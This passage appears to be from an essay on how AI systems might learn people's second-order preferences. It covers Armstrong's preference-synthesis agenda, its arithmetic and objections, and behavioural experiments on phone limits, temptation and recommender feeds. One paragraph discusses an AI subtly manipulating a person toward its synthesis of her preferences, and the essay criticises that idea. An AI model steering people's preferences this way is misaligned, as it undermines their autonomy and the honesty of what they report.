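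The reply rebuts the conjecture but not the negated explanation. Physicists can tolerate two stray minus signs in their laws because the signs cancel in every prediction. An AI meant to serve Ruth keeps the reward function but discards the planner, so one minus sign is left with nothing to cancel it.

People can judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. One such assumption might be that Ruth's wish to prefer sleep is evidence about her reward function, and that her late nights are evidence about her planner. But Armstrong and Mindermann also caution that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so a system can't simply adopt whatever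 a person says about her own rationality.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms the problem in more practical settings, pointing out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits behaviour perfectly. For Ruth, this gives ln 0.8, or −0.22, for videos and ln 0.2, or −1.61, for sleep. The gap is 1.39, the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted reward therefore only restates her behaviour, unless we have independent reason to think that she acts on her values in the way the model assumes.

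An observer can learn more by intervening. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. If she misperceives a fixed share of successes and failures, her choices are statistically identical to those of an unbiased user facing different success rates. Suppose she notices 90% of successes and mistakes 20% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time then looks to her like one that succeeds 62% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. Confirmation bias is easier to expose, because it depends on what she already believes. If the system makes her favourite option fail many times in a row, she will keep choosing it if she is biased and sufficiently confident, whereas an unbiased user will abandon it. This test only detects distorted beliefs, so it would find nothing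 wrong in Ruth's case, since she has no false beliefs about her videos and might go on wanting them however clearly she saw them.

Another approach is to write the normative assumptions in by hand. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reinterprets people's feedback only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that they choose less rationally, and acknowledges that overriding what someone explicitly said risks paternalism. Asking Ruth which of her desires she approves of would be less paternalistic than consulting a list of common human errors.

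### Partial preferences and short questions

Armstrong set out to build the missing assumptions deliberately. He published a research agenda in June 2019 and explained it that September in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The agenda aims to produce a utility function for one person at one time, which an AI could then act on. The function need only be good enough to avoid disasters and respect the person's strong preferences.

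Armstrong starts from a person's mental models, because behaviour alone isn't enough to determine their preferences. A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes within a mental model, between situations that differ in only one respect. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and wanting to avoid an alley for fear of a mugger. Each partial preference has a weight that represents its strength. Two people who behave identically can have different mental models, so this definition avoids the impossibility proof. Armstrong acknowledges that this relies on a normative assumption, because no fact about the world requires us to count these comparisons as the person's preferences.

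Finding these preferences is the hard part, because someone has to work out which brain states represent "rich", "alley" or "I". This is known as the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes to solve it empirically, by checking which internal states predict which facts about the world. He told the Future of Life Institute that this part of the project matters most, although people argue more about how to combine the preferences afterwards.

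At any moment a person is thinking about very few of her preferences. Armstrong fills in the rest with "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that stay close to her ordinary experience. One could ask Ruth, "If your phone died at eleven tonight, would you be relieved?" The question would no longer qualify if an hour's lecture on sleep came first, because the lecture might create the preference she reports. His earlier post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) gives the example of someone with no opinion on liposuction, who may come to oppose it if the description begins with lazy people cheating, and to favour it if it begins with efficient people optimising.

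In the 2018 post, the AI would instead estimate how strongly a person would hold each value in the future, averaged over futures in which it did not manipulate her. This could work badly for people with second-order preferences. In Armstrong's example, a man values being slim and disciplined, but the AI predicts that dieting will make him miserable and that he will soon accept his weaknesses, so it gives his present ideal a low weight. Ruth's wish would also get a low weight if she were likely to give up on it, even though giving up might be what she fears. The 2019 agenda handles this better because it focuses on what she prefers now.

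### Adding the preferences up

The next step is to turn thousands of narrow comparisons into one utility function. Machine learning groups similar comparisons and extends them to new situations. The method then puts them on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. Armstrong thinks the sum will usually produce compromises. For instance, a man with both altruistic and murderous tendencies might do charity work and play violent games online.

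Armstrong gave the Future of Life Institute two reasons for wanting a utility function even though human preferences are untidy. Agents with inconsistent preferences tend to lose value pointlessly, which pushes them towards consistency, and he would rather choose a stable result than let preferences drift to one. He was also wary of reflective equilibrium, which philosophers often recommend and in which a person revises her preferences until all the levels agree. He objected that this is very easy to reach by having few preferences, or none, and that a messy combination of her preferences is less likely to lose something she values.

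The common scale can produce strange results. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. Because no preference linked the belt situations to the floor situations, the method gave both groups the same average value. Some positions on the belt therefore scored higher than the floor, although by common sense none should. A person's preferences have many more gaps than the robot's, and an arbitrary rule would have to fill each one.

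Armstrong makes an exception to simple addition for what he calls identity preferences, which concern the kind of person one is. These seem more fragile than preferences about the world, so he suggests combining some of them with a smoothed minimum. If Ruth scores 9 for being a good friend and 1 for being in charge of her own evenings, the sum is the same as for scores of 5 and 5. A minimum gives a much lower result, because being an excellent friend doesn't make up for having so little control over her evenings.

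### Raising and lowering the weights

Armstrong uses meta-preferences, his word for preferences about preferences, to adjust the weights. A preference gains weight if the person endorses it and loses weight if she disapproves of it, but in the 2018 post the weight can't fall below zero. A woman who says she doesn't want to care about being slim is asking for that preference to stop counting, and it would be a mistake to infer that she wants to be fat. Likewise, Ruth's disapproval could at most reduce the weight of her preference for the videos to zero. It couldn't make the assistant treat watching them as a harm.

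In an invented example, Ruth's preference for videos weighs 5 and her preference for sleep weighs 4, so the sum favours videos. If her meta-preference halves the weight of videos to 2.5, the sum favours sleep. If her meta-preference is mild and cuts the weight only by a tenth, to 4.5, the sum still favours videos.

The method can therefore give weight to a second-order preference without always letting it prevail, which is what Franklin and colleagues asked for. Armstrong says that a weak meta-preference, such as a vague desire to live up to some standard, need not override strong love for a particular person. But his method needs a source for its numbers. Ruth can probably say whether she disapproves of her craving, and even whether she disapproves strongly. It is much less clear that she could say whether her disapproval should cut the craving's weight by a tenth or by half, and in this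 example the choice between those figures changes the verdict.

Bruckner would object that halving the weight of Ruth's craving sends her to bed tonight whether or not it changes her tastes. Armstrong could answer that if she wants the craving to have less influence on what she does, lowering its weight tonight is what she asked for. If she only wants to be rid of the craving, her wish belongs in the sum as an identity preference, alongside her preferences for videos and sleep. Using the wish to lower the craving's weight as well would count it twice.

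### Many levels in numbers

Armstrong requires meta-preferences to be ordered so that each one refers only to preferences below it. The calculation starts at the top and works down. Ruth's opinion of her wish adjusts the wish, and the adjusted wish then adjusts the craving. This raises the regress objection again, because the calculation cannot start if a person's preferences have no highest level.

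We can extend the illustration to see when that matters. Let each further level cancel a share *d* of the level below it. With two levels, the weight of videos is 5 × (1 − d). A third level weakens the second, which restores part of the weight, and a fourth level weakens the third. The table gives the weight of videos for several values of d:

| Number of levels | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 |
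|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.55 | 3.75 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.545 | 3.125 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Settles near | 4.55 | 3.33 | 2.78 | Never settles |

In general the weight follows an alternating series, which has a finite total whenever d is less than 1:

$$5\,(1 - d + d^2 - d^3 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 + d}$$

So endless levels can still give a definite answer. With d = 0.5, a calculation that starts at the fourth level gives 3.125, and adding more levels could never raise the result above 3.44, so sleep, which scores 4, ranks higher in either case. A designer could therefore start at any reasonably high level and ignore the levels above it.

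Setting d = 1 means that a higher-order preference completely overrides the one below it. The weight then alternates between 5 and 0 forever, and the verdict depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. The regress is therefore most damaging to people who want to give second-order preferences the most power. They can avoid this problem if people have only two or three levels, as Stump argued and as Stanovich thinks is realistic for most people, but then they need to know exactly how many levels each person has.

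Stopping at the second level can be a mistake even when d is small. With d = 0.22, videos have a weight of 3.9 after two levels, so sleep wins. A third level raises that weight to 4.14, and it settles near 4.10, so videos win. When the options are this close, an interviewer who never asks Ruth what she thinks of her own wish may wrongly choose sleep for her.

The calculation assumes that every level opposes the one below it by the same share, but people rarely oppose their own preferences at every level. If Ruth is content with her wish, her third level cancels nothing, and the weight set at the second level doesn't change. The calculation also assumes that d means the same thing at every level, though a person's doubts about her wish may be stronger or weaker than the wish itself. If each level were stronger than the one below it, the weights might not converge.

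More importantly, the arithmetic addresses only the level regress, not the authority regress. Nothing in it justifies giving the craving a starting weight of 5 or letting Ruth's wish cancel half of it. Watson and Bratman were trying to answer this kind of question.

### Preferences about the method

Some people also care about how the method combines their preferences. A philosopher might want simple principles to count for more, or higher-level preferences to outrank lower-level ones. Armstrong's procedure collects these preferences, combines them by the standard method, and uses the result to change how it combines the person's other preferences.

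In the toy model, the robot penalises any preference whose strength varies with the wording of the question by subtracting the standard deviation from the weight. Suppose Ruth's preference for videos has an average weight of 5 but a standard deviation of 2, because she answers very differently at noon and at midnight. Her preference for sleep has a weight of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After the subtraction, videos have a weight of 3 and sleep has 3.5, so sleep ranks higher.

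However, the method combines this altered result with the standard one, weighting the altered result by the strength of Ruth's preference about the method and the standard result by a default weight. The standard result favours videos by 1 and the altered result favours sleep by 0.5, so the verdict changes only if her preference is more than twice as strong as the default weight. The designer has to choose that weight, because it is part of the procedure rather than one of Ruth's preferences.

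Armstrong accepts that some of his choices are arbitrary, and hopes that most reasonable versions will avoid disaster. That is plausible, because nearly everyone has strong and varied reasons to reject catastrophes. It is less reassuring about Ruth's evenings, where small differences in weight decide between two outcomes and neither is a disaster.

### What Armstrong conceded, and Wei Dai's objection

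The ordering of levels leaves out preferences that refer to themselves or to each other in a circle. "Penalise all simple meta-preferences" is itself a simple meta-preference, so applying it would lower its own weight. In the 2018 post, Armstrong had set every value's endorsement of itself to zero and tried to resolve circles by averaging over all possible orders. For example, Ruth might want to stop policing her tastes, with weight 2, and also to keep improving them, with weight 1, where each preference subtracts its weight from the other. Applying the first preference first leaves it at 2 and reduces the second to 0. Applying the second first leaves it at 1 and reduces the first to 1. The average weights are 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

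This always gives an answer, but Ruth has no particular reason to accept it, since neither order reflects anything about her. The 2019 agenda lists self-reference among its unsolved problems.

Armstrong was more worried that many people would reject an AI's account of what they really prefer simply because it came from a machine. He discussed this reaction in 2018 under the heading "You're not the boss of me!" A better synthesis of someone's preferences can't satisfy a preference for rejecting any imposed synthesis. In 2019 he suggested involving people in constructing the synthesis so that they would accept it more readily. He also raised the possibility that the AI might subtly manipulate a person towards the result, if we were confident that the result was safe. That would defeat much of the purpose of asking the person, because an AI allowed to adjust people's preferences to match its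 own estimate can make any estimate come true. Later researchers studied AI influence on preferences as a danger in its own right.

The method can also keep bad values. It removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes, so a man who wants to protect trees because he believes they can think keeps only the preference to protect them *if* they can think. But if he is cruel and has no meta-preference against cruelty, his utility function will include the cruelty. Yudkowsky's Fred, by contrast, had an ideal opposed to his hatred. Armstrong leaves protecting other people to a later stage, in which someone combines many individuals' utility functions and might first remove preferences for harming others.

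The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a problem with an earlier step. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could extend such partial preferences to all possible situations. Dai replied that this looked like a very hard philosophical problem, and that people extend their concepts by doing philosophy, which nobody knew how to teach a machine. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet up to the task. He thought the problem was part of symbol grounding, though classifying it that way does not make it easier to solve.

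Dai's objection is the most serious for the agenda as a whole, because weights are useless until we know what the preferences are about. It affects second-order preferences as much as any others. Ruth wishes that she didn't want "these videos". If her assistant starts composing bedtime stories that are just as hard to stop, it is unclear whether her wish covers them, and she may never have thought about it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong himself considered such gaps a harder problem than contradictions, changes of mind or manipulation. He used them to argue against moving too quickly into futures where people's moral categories break down.

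Dai also distrusted meta-preferences, since many people seem to have terrible ones. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may be wise, but it lets someone other than the person decide when her second-order preferences should count.

### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

Armstrong continued to refine the agenda, working through the toy model later in 2019 and posting another possible preference algorithm in April 2021. He invented the robot in the toy model because he couldn't find a real learning system with suitably overlapping and contradictory preferences that was also easy to inspect. The example shows that the steps fit together, but not that anyone could measure the weights in a human.

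By September 2022 Armstrong had moved to a company called Aligned AI and was working on the problem Dai had pressed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes "model splintering", which happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts sensibly to the new situation. He now mentions fitting low-level values to a person's meta-preferences, or starting from the meta-preferences instead, as options among several, and says nobody yet knows which will work better. He thinks the question is more experimental than theoretical.

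His example is an AI that learns from photographs in which every smiling person has the caption "happy" and every unsmiling person has the caption "sad". The AI could be learning to recognise either the expressions or the captions, because the two always match. When it encounters a frowning face with the caption "happy", it should detect the mismatch and produce both possible interpretations of its goal.

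Ruth presents an assistant with the same kind of split. If it has learned mostly from people like Maya, what its users watch and what they approve of watching have always matched. Concept extrapolation might let it list "what Ruth watches" and "what Ruth approves of" as two possible goals. But it would need evidence that the two can differ, and a record of Ruth's evenings doesn't contain any.

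## Experiments on what people wish they preferred, 2018 to 2026

Economists and psychologists have collected some of the evidence that Ruth's record lacks, but their methods capture different wishes. Ruth might wish that the videos were unavailable tonight, which is a wish about her options. She might wish that she would go to bed even with the videos available, which is a wish about her choice and is close to Frankfurt's second-order volition. Or she might wish that she didn't want the videos at all, which is a wish about her taste. She could have any one of these wishes without the others, so an experimenter who finds one can't assume the rest.

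### Paying to lose an option

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models people who would rather not have a tempting option available. In the model, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses something from it. If she prefers a menu with only an apple to one with an apple and a brownie, the brownie tempts her, and her choice of menu reveals this before she has to face it. In standard economic theory, the brownie would do no harm, because someone who was going to eat the apple could ignore it.

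As in Ji's formula for the alcoholic's neutral option, the value of a menu is the highest v + u on the menu minus the highest u. An option's v is how good it is in her calm judgement, and its u is how tempting it is. When the time comes, she takes the option with the highest v + u. If another option is more tempting, resisting it lowers the menu's value by the difference in u.

Suppose that sleep is worth 10 to Ruth and doesn't tempt her, and that videos are worth 4. The value of each menu then depends on how tempting the videos are:

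| Menu | Videos tempt her somewhat (u = 5) | Videos tempt her a lot (u = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep only | 10 | 10 |
| Sleep or videos | 5, and she sleeps | 4, and she watches |
| Videos only | 4 | 4 |

In both columns she would pay to lock her phone away. When the temptation is moderate, she would pay even though she expects to go to bed anyway, because resisting is unpleasant. To tell which column she is in, an experimenter has to ask how she ranks having the free choice against having to watch. She ranks the free choice higher only if she expects to resist.

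Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tried this on 120 people in a laboratory at New York University. Everyone wrote down something incredible or strange that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope in front of the group and looked surprised. Participants then did a dull task in which they watched a four-digit number that changed every second for 45 minutes. At five random moments they had to type the last number they had seen, and each correct answer earned them \$2. To read the story during the task, they had to give up the pay for one of the five answers.

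Before they started, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice. Their ranking affected the odds of getting each menu, but half the time the computer gave them the free choice regardless. This let Toussaert watch how people handled a temptation they had asked her to remove.

Of the 120 participants, 43 (36%) ranked no access first, the free choice second and guaranteed access last, like Ruth when the videos tempt her somewhat. Random rankings would have produced this pattern about 8% of the time. Only three people had the ranking of someone who expects to give in. When Toussaert reclassified everyone by how many cents or extra minutes of the task they would give up for their preferred menu, the number with the first pattern fell from 43 to 28, or 23%. People in the original group of 43 predicted their own self-control well. Of the 27 who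 ended up with a free choice, one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants.

Participants who were curious about the story offered an average of 20 cents to have it removed, compared with 7 cents from those who were not. Those who thought they might give in and read it offered no more than the others, so participants were mostly not paying to stop themselves from reading. This suggests that they disliked feeling drawn to the story, which is closer to objecting to a craving than anything in Ruth's record.

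But Toussaert allows for a more ordinary explanation, that people may have offered to pay just to earn more, without objecting to being curious. People with a free choice gave 3.8 correct answers on average, and people without access gave 4.2. At \$2 an answer, the distraction cost about 80 cents, far more than the 14 cents that the 43 offered on average to avoid it. The estimate is rough, because the sample was small and the menus weren't assigned purely by chance, but the lost earnings were still a good enough reason to pay.

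Another 25 people ranked the free choice first and no access second. Only two of the 21 who got the free choice read the story. Economists usually assume that such people want to keep their options open in case their tastes change. Under Ji's model, some of them may instead have wanted credit for resisting, which they could earn only if the story was available. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory excludes both motives, and Toussaert's design doesn't separate them. A designer who concluded from the 43 that people like to have temptations removed would have been wrong about these 25.

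### Limits on a phone

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied the temptation to use smartphones. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and analysed the 1,933 who completed the 12-week study. A random 60% could use an app to set daily time limits on their other apps. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, some people could extend it at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all.

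Although nobody paid participants to set limits, 78% still had limits in the final weeks that would have restricted their earlier level of use. Access to the limits reduced time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants gave up \$4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

This is strong evidence that many people wanted to choose differently, because they repeatedly acted on the wish and paid for it. It is weaker evidence about their tastes. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance. By that definition, anyone whose preference switches between noon and night has the problem, whatever she thinks of her tastes. In the researchers' model, such problems account for 31% of use. Brookings' policy brief on the experiment, *Digital addiction*, rounds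 this to about one-third. The figure does not measure how much use people would give up if they had the tastes they wished for.

People's use of the limits also left it unclear what they wanted. If applied strictly to their earlier use, the limits would have saved 53 minutes a day across all apps. The actual saving was much smaller, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. A system that learned from this behaviour would have a record of Ruth setting a limit on Monday and extending it on Tuesday, but would still need a way to determine which action better reflected what she wanted.

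Some people may have set limits to please the researchers. Before the experiment, only 23% said they were moderately or very interested in limits, and 34% were not interested at all. The survey then guided people through choosing a limit for each app and encouraged them to apply it. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the limits would have had less effect without this help. They also discuss Mariana Carrera and colleagues' finding that people may accept restrictions because they feel the experimenter expects it, or because they choose carelessly. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, and that people who set tighter limits also tended to report more addiction and more desire to cut down. This makes carelessness unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a wish to look good, which could affect both the limits and the survey answers.

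The researchers also asked people directly whether they used their smartphone too much, too little or the right amount. They made each answer seem acceptable by first saying that some people feel they use their phone too much, while others are happy with their use or would like to use it more. Even so, only 0.5% said too little, while 42% said the right amount. Those who said too much wanted to cut their use by 34% on average. But the researchers asked how much people would ideally use the phone, not how much they would ideally want to use it. A new father who loves his phone and wants more time with the baby would give the same answer as Ruth.

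Another part of the experiment is relevant to Bruckner's proposal that Ruth's second-order preference counts tonight only if tonight affects what she will want later. For three weeks, some participants could earn \$2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Participants had predicted that the effect would last. An assistant therefore has some reason to think that a few weeks of early nights would change Ruth's habits, although it can't tell from the data whether she would stop wanting the videos or just get used to not opening them.

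### Choosing rules and breaking them

The studies of phone limits and hidden stories concerned particular temptations. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead asked people about general rules for their preferences. One of the six rules was transitivity, which excludes circular preferences. Such a rule divides whole preference orderings into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so a preference for it is a simple meta-ranking in Sen's sense.

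Nielsen and Rehbeck ran the main experiment with 224 people at Ohio State University and a shorter one with 500 people online. In the laboratory, they explained each rule with coloured circles and then let participants adopt it. If that decision counted for payment, the rule determined the participant's choice between lotteries. Participants then chose between lotteries themselves, in problems designed to catch them breaking the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them each rule they had adopted beside the choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

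About 85% of participants wanted to follow a given rule, but they broke it about as often as those who had rejected it. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

The researchers wrote an opposite for each rule to check whether people were simply agreeing with whatever sounded official. One opposite required anybody who chose A over B and B over C to choose C over A. People adopted the opposites only about 10% of the time, so blind agreement is unlikely to explain the 85%. The opposites don't test whether a rule appealed to people because it sounded clever. In the online experiment, people with lower scores on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rules. Some of them may have deferred to the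 rule because the researchers had pointed out a conflict.

The experiment offers value learning a way to handle conflicts between people's choices and the rules they want to follow. Silva-Leander tried to infer reasoned motives from the choices of many people, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each person her own conflict and let her decide what to do about it. A designer who always followed the rule, or always followed the choice, would have got many of these cases wrong. In the third of cases where people kept both, there was no settled answer to find at that point.

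We shouldn't expect the same figures for Ruth. Transitivity is about how preferences fit together, and hers could be perfectly transitive with videos ranked first. People also don't crave intransitive choices between lotteries. Participants who noticed a slip could correct it as easily as an arithmetic mistake, but Ruth keeps watching videos even though she notices her slip every night.

### Articles people would ideally want to read

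Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to building second-order preferences into a working system, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked two questions about each. One was "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" The other replaced "do you actually" with "would you ideally". Participants also rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later.

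The researchers used these answers to train two sets of models, one to predict what a person actually wanted to read and one to predict the person's ideal preference. New participants rated only how likely they were to read or save 42 of the articles. The system then recommended one of the remaining ten, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. This main study had 6,488 participants, and the important comparison involves the 2,504 for whom the actual and ideal models would have picked different articles. The ideal model was more likely to pick an article with personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to pick one about a paternity scandal.

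Everyone read the recommended article in the end, so the later ratings don't come only from people who were keen on it. Apart from the first and last rows, the ratings use a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Chosen by actual preference | Chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
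| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | \$1.84 | \$2.19 |

People valued the ideal recommendations more but enjoyed them less and were less drawn to them, so a system trained on clicks would have learned to recommend the scandal instead.

How far this applies to Ruth depends partly on how much people give up. Khambatta and colleagues used their training data to check what each model would have recommended. On a 100-point scale, people's actual desire to read was 56.5 for the article chosen by actual preference and 52.1 for the one chosen by ideal preference. Their ideal desire to read was 50.3 for the first and 65.1 for the second. People following the ideal recommendation would therefore give up about 4 points of actual desire and gain about 15 points of ideal desire. Most people would accept that exchange. At eleven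 at night, Ruth might have to give up 40 points to gain 15, and we can't tell from the experiment whether she would thank the system for it.

The word "ideally" is also ambiguous. A man who says he would ideally want to read an article about pensions may wish that pensions interested him, which would be a second-order preference. But he may only mean that he would read it if he had a free afternoon, or that he ought to read it. Each meaning calls for a different recommendation. If he is short of time, the system should save the article for when he has more. If he wishes he were interested, it could look for a writer who makes pensions interesting.

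Putting the two questions side by side, with the contrasting words in capitals, may also have led people to look for a difference they wouldn't otherwise have noticed. People had nothing to lose by claiming to prefer articles about pensions to articles about paternity scandals. The later ratings only partly address this worry, because someone who wants to seem serious will give the finance article a high ideal rating and then report that reading it was time well spent. The amounts people said they would pay were hypothetical too.

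### What people say they want in a feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranking relied on predictions of behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering. Participants read both sets in mixed order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

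The platform's selection contained more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. The selection also left people feeling worse about that side. Participants didn't prefer the political tweets that the platform's ranking selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time there. Someone inferring preferences from that behaviour would have concluded that people preferred the ranking.

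The researchers also assembled a third feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. Stated preferences therefore call for some caution, because people may sincerely ask for a feed that flatters them. The researchers built this feed by rearranging tweets that participants had already rated, so this part of the study can't show whether people would have kept using it for a month.

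The more reflective preferences that Milli and colleagues contrast with behaviour are still first-order, because they are about which tweets people want to see. A woman asked whether she wants to see an insulting tweet could say "no" because it bores her, because it upsets her, or because she enjoys insults and wishes she didn't. Only the last reason involves a second-order preference, and it is the one she is least likely to admit to a researcher.

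If insults bore her, a platform can remove them, but if she enjoys them and wishes she didn't, removing them may help or may lead her to look for them elsewhere. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits cut the time participants spent on the six targeted apps and browsers, but about half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone.

### Brown's case for asking

Khambatta and Milli both found that behaviour was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. Brown (2026) goes further in *Recommended Selves*, claiming that a system can't infer second-order preferences from behavioural signals at all, so it has to ask people. Following Frankfurt, Brown holds that people live more authentically when they act on desires they endorse, and he thinks recommender systems hinder this by design.

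He reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts. It adds together the probability that the user will like a post, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share, and 4 times the expected viewing time. These are all predictions of what the user will do. The formula subtracts points if the post is likely to be clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account.

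Suppose a user scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The system records the same twelve seconds whatever the reason, and Brown lists several possible reasons. The user may enjoy such videos and want more, or think them a waste of time and want something else. She may have watched because she hated the video, or not watched at all because her spouse was talking to her.

The example is convincing, but it supports a slightly different point, because whether she was watching and whether she would like other videos better are questions about her attention and her first-order preferences. Twelve seconds of viewing hardly reveal even those. Ruth's case supports Brown better, because after 100 evenings her first-order preference for videos is clear, but her wish still can't be observed.

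A bigger difficulty is that Brown cites the phone-limit experiment as evidence that people use social media against their second-order desires. Setting a limit is behaviour, so if Brown can infer from limits that people object to their own habits, a platform can too.

People also influence their feeds in less obvious ways. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed people on whether they had ever deliberately liked or watched something to get similar recommendations, or avoided an item to see less of its kind. A woman who skips a video she badly wants to watch, because she wants to see fewer like it tomorrow, is managing her own temptations. If the platform records only the skip, it will wrongly count it as a lack of interest.

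Behaviour of this kind is evidence but not proof. Suppose that half of a platform's heavy users are like Ruth and half are like Maya, and that 60% of users like Ruth set a limit while 20% of those like Maya do, perhaps before exams. If a user sets a limit, the chance that she is like Ruth rises from 50% to 75%. If she doesn't, it falls to 33%. Either result would help a designer but wouldn't justify locking anyone's phone.

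Estimating the 60% and the 20% requires knowing which users were like Ruth. A record of limits can't show that, for the same reason that a record of evenings can't, so a researcher eventually has to ask some of them. A weaker version of Brown's conclusion therefore seems right: a system can't learn about second-order preferences from behaviour until somebody has asked enough people what they wish. Khambatta and colleagues' system worked in roughly this way. It predicted the ideal preferences of the 6,488 people in the main study from ratings of other articles, without asking them, because 898 people had already been asked for theirs.

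The model's top choice was among a person's own top three of the ten articles at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random picks. That may be good enough for recommending news. But a system that wrongly attributed Ruth's wish to Maya, because most women with Maya's habits had it, would be trying to change a habit she likes. It would be safer to use such predictions to decide whom to ask, and to wait for the answer before changing anything important.

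Brown suggests several ways of asking, including occasional surveys and recommenders that let people say in conversation what they want to see more of. He acknowledges that many users ignore existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts like this one, but replies that this finding covers only those controls. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect that someone who won't press a button will start a conversation instead. People who do take the trouble may also be unusual. If mostly unhappy users speak up, a designer could wrongly conclude that nearly everyone is like Ruth.

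Brown accepts that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks about it. For example, a lawyer might realise that she wants to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. That may be a real discovery or just the effect of a leading question on a bad day. Brown suggests that a platform could tell users which group's content they often engage with and ask if they want more of it. The same approach applied to Ruth might produce "We've noticed that you often watch past midnight. Would you like some help with that?" Maya might well say yes, since the question implies that something is wrong.

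### Asking about the taste itself

The methods can be compared by what a person's answer is about and what it costs to give:

| Method | What the answer is about | Cost of answering | Main risk of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to remove a story (Toussaert) | An option, and perhaps the strain of resisting it | A few cents or minutes | Wanting to earn more looks like disliking temptation |
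| Setting phone limits (Allcott and colleagues) | Later choices | Lost access, and some money | The survey encourages people to set them |
| Reporting ideal phone use (Allcott and colleagues) | Later choices | None | Cutting down sounds responsible |
| Adopting rules (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | The pattern of one's choices | Control over a paid choice | Deferring to a rule once someone points out a conflict |
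| Rating ideal wanting (Khambatta and colleagues) | Possibly the taste | None | "Ideally" has several meanings |
| Rating tweets (Milli and colleagues) | Options | None | People may hide what they enjoy |

The methods with real stakes measure preferences over options and choices, while the only question that comes close to the taste itself has no stakes. This is partly because experimenters can offer to remove a temptation, as Toussaert did with the story, but not the curiosity that makes it tempting. Temporary payments that change habits may be the nearest substitute. A researcher could compare what people would pay for a programme that helps only while it lasts with what they would pay for one that also makes the videos less appealing afterwards. The difference would be a rough price for the change of taste, although it would also include the value of the extra sleep.

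Better wording could remove some of that confusion without using money. The interviewer could keep Ruth's behavior the same and vary only what she wants: "Suppose you go to bed at eleven either way. Would you rather lie there wanting the videos, or not wanting them?" Nearly everyone would choose not to lie awake craving something, so the answer would mostly reflect a dislike of discomfort. A second question could remove the discomfort: "Suppose you still loved the videos, always stopped at eleven without any trouble, and slept well. Would it bother you that you loved them?" Greenspan, who objected only to the smoking and its ill effects, would presumably have said no to a version about cigarettes, while the man embarrassed by his love of gossip shows would say yes.

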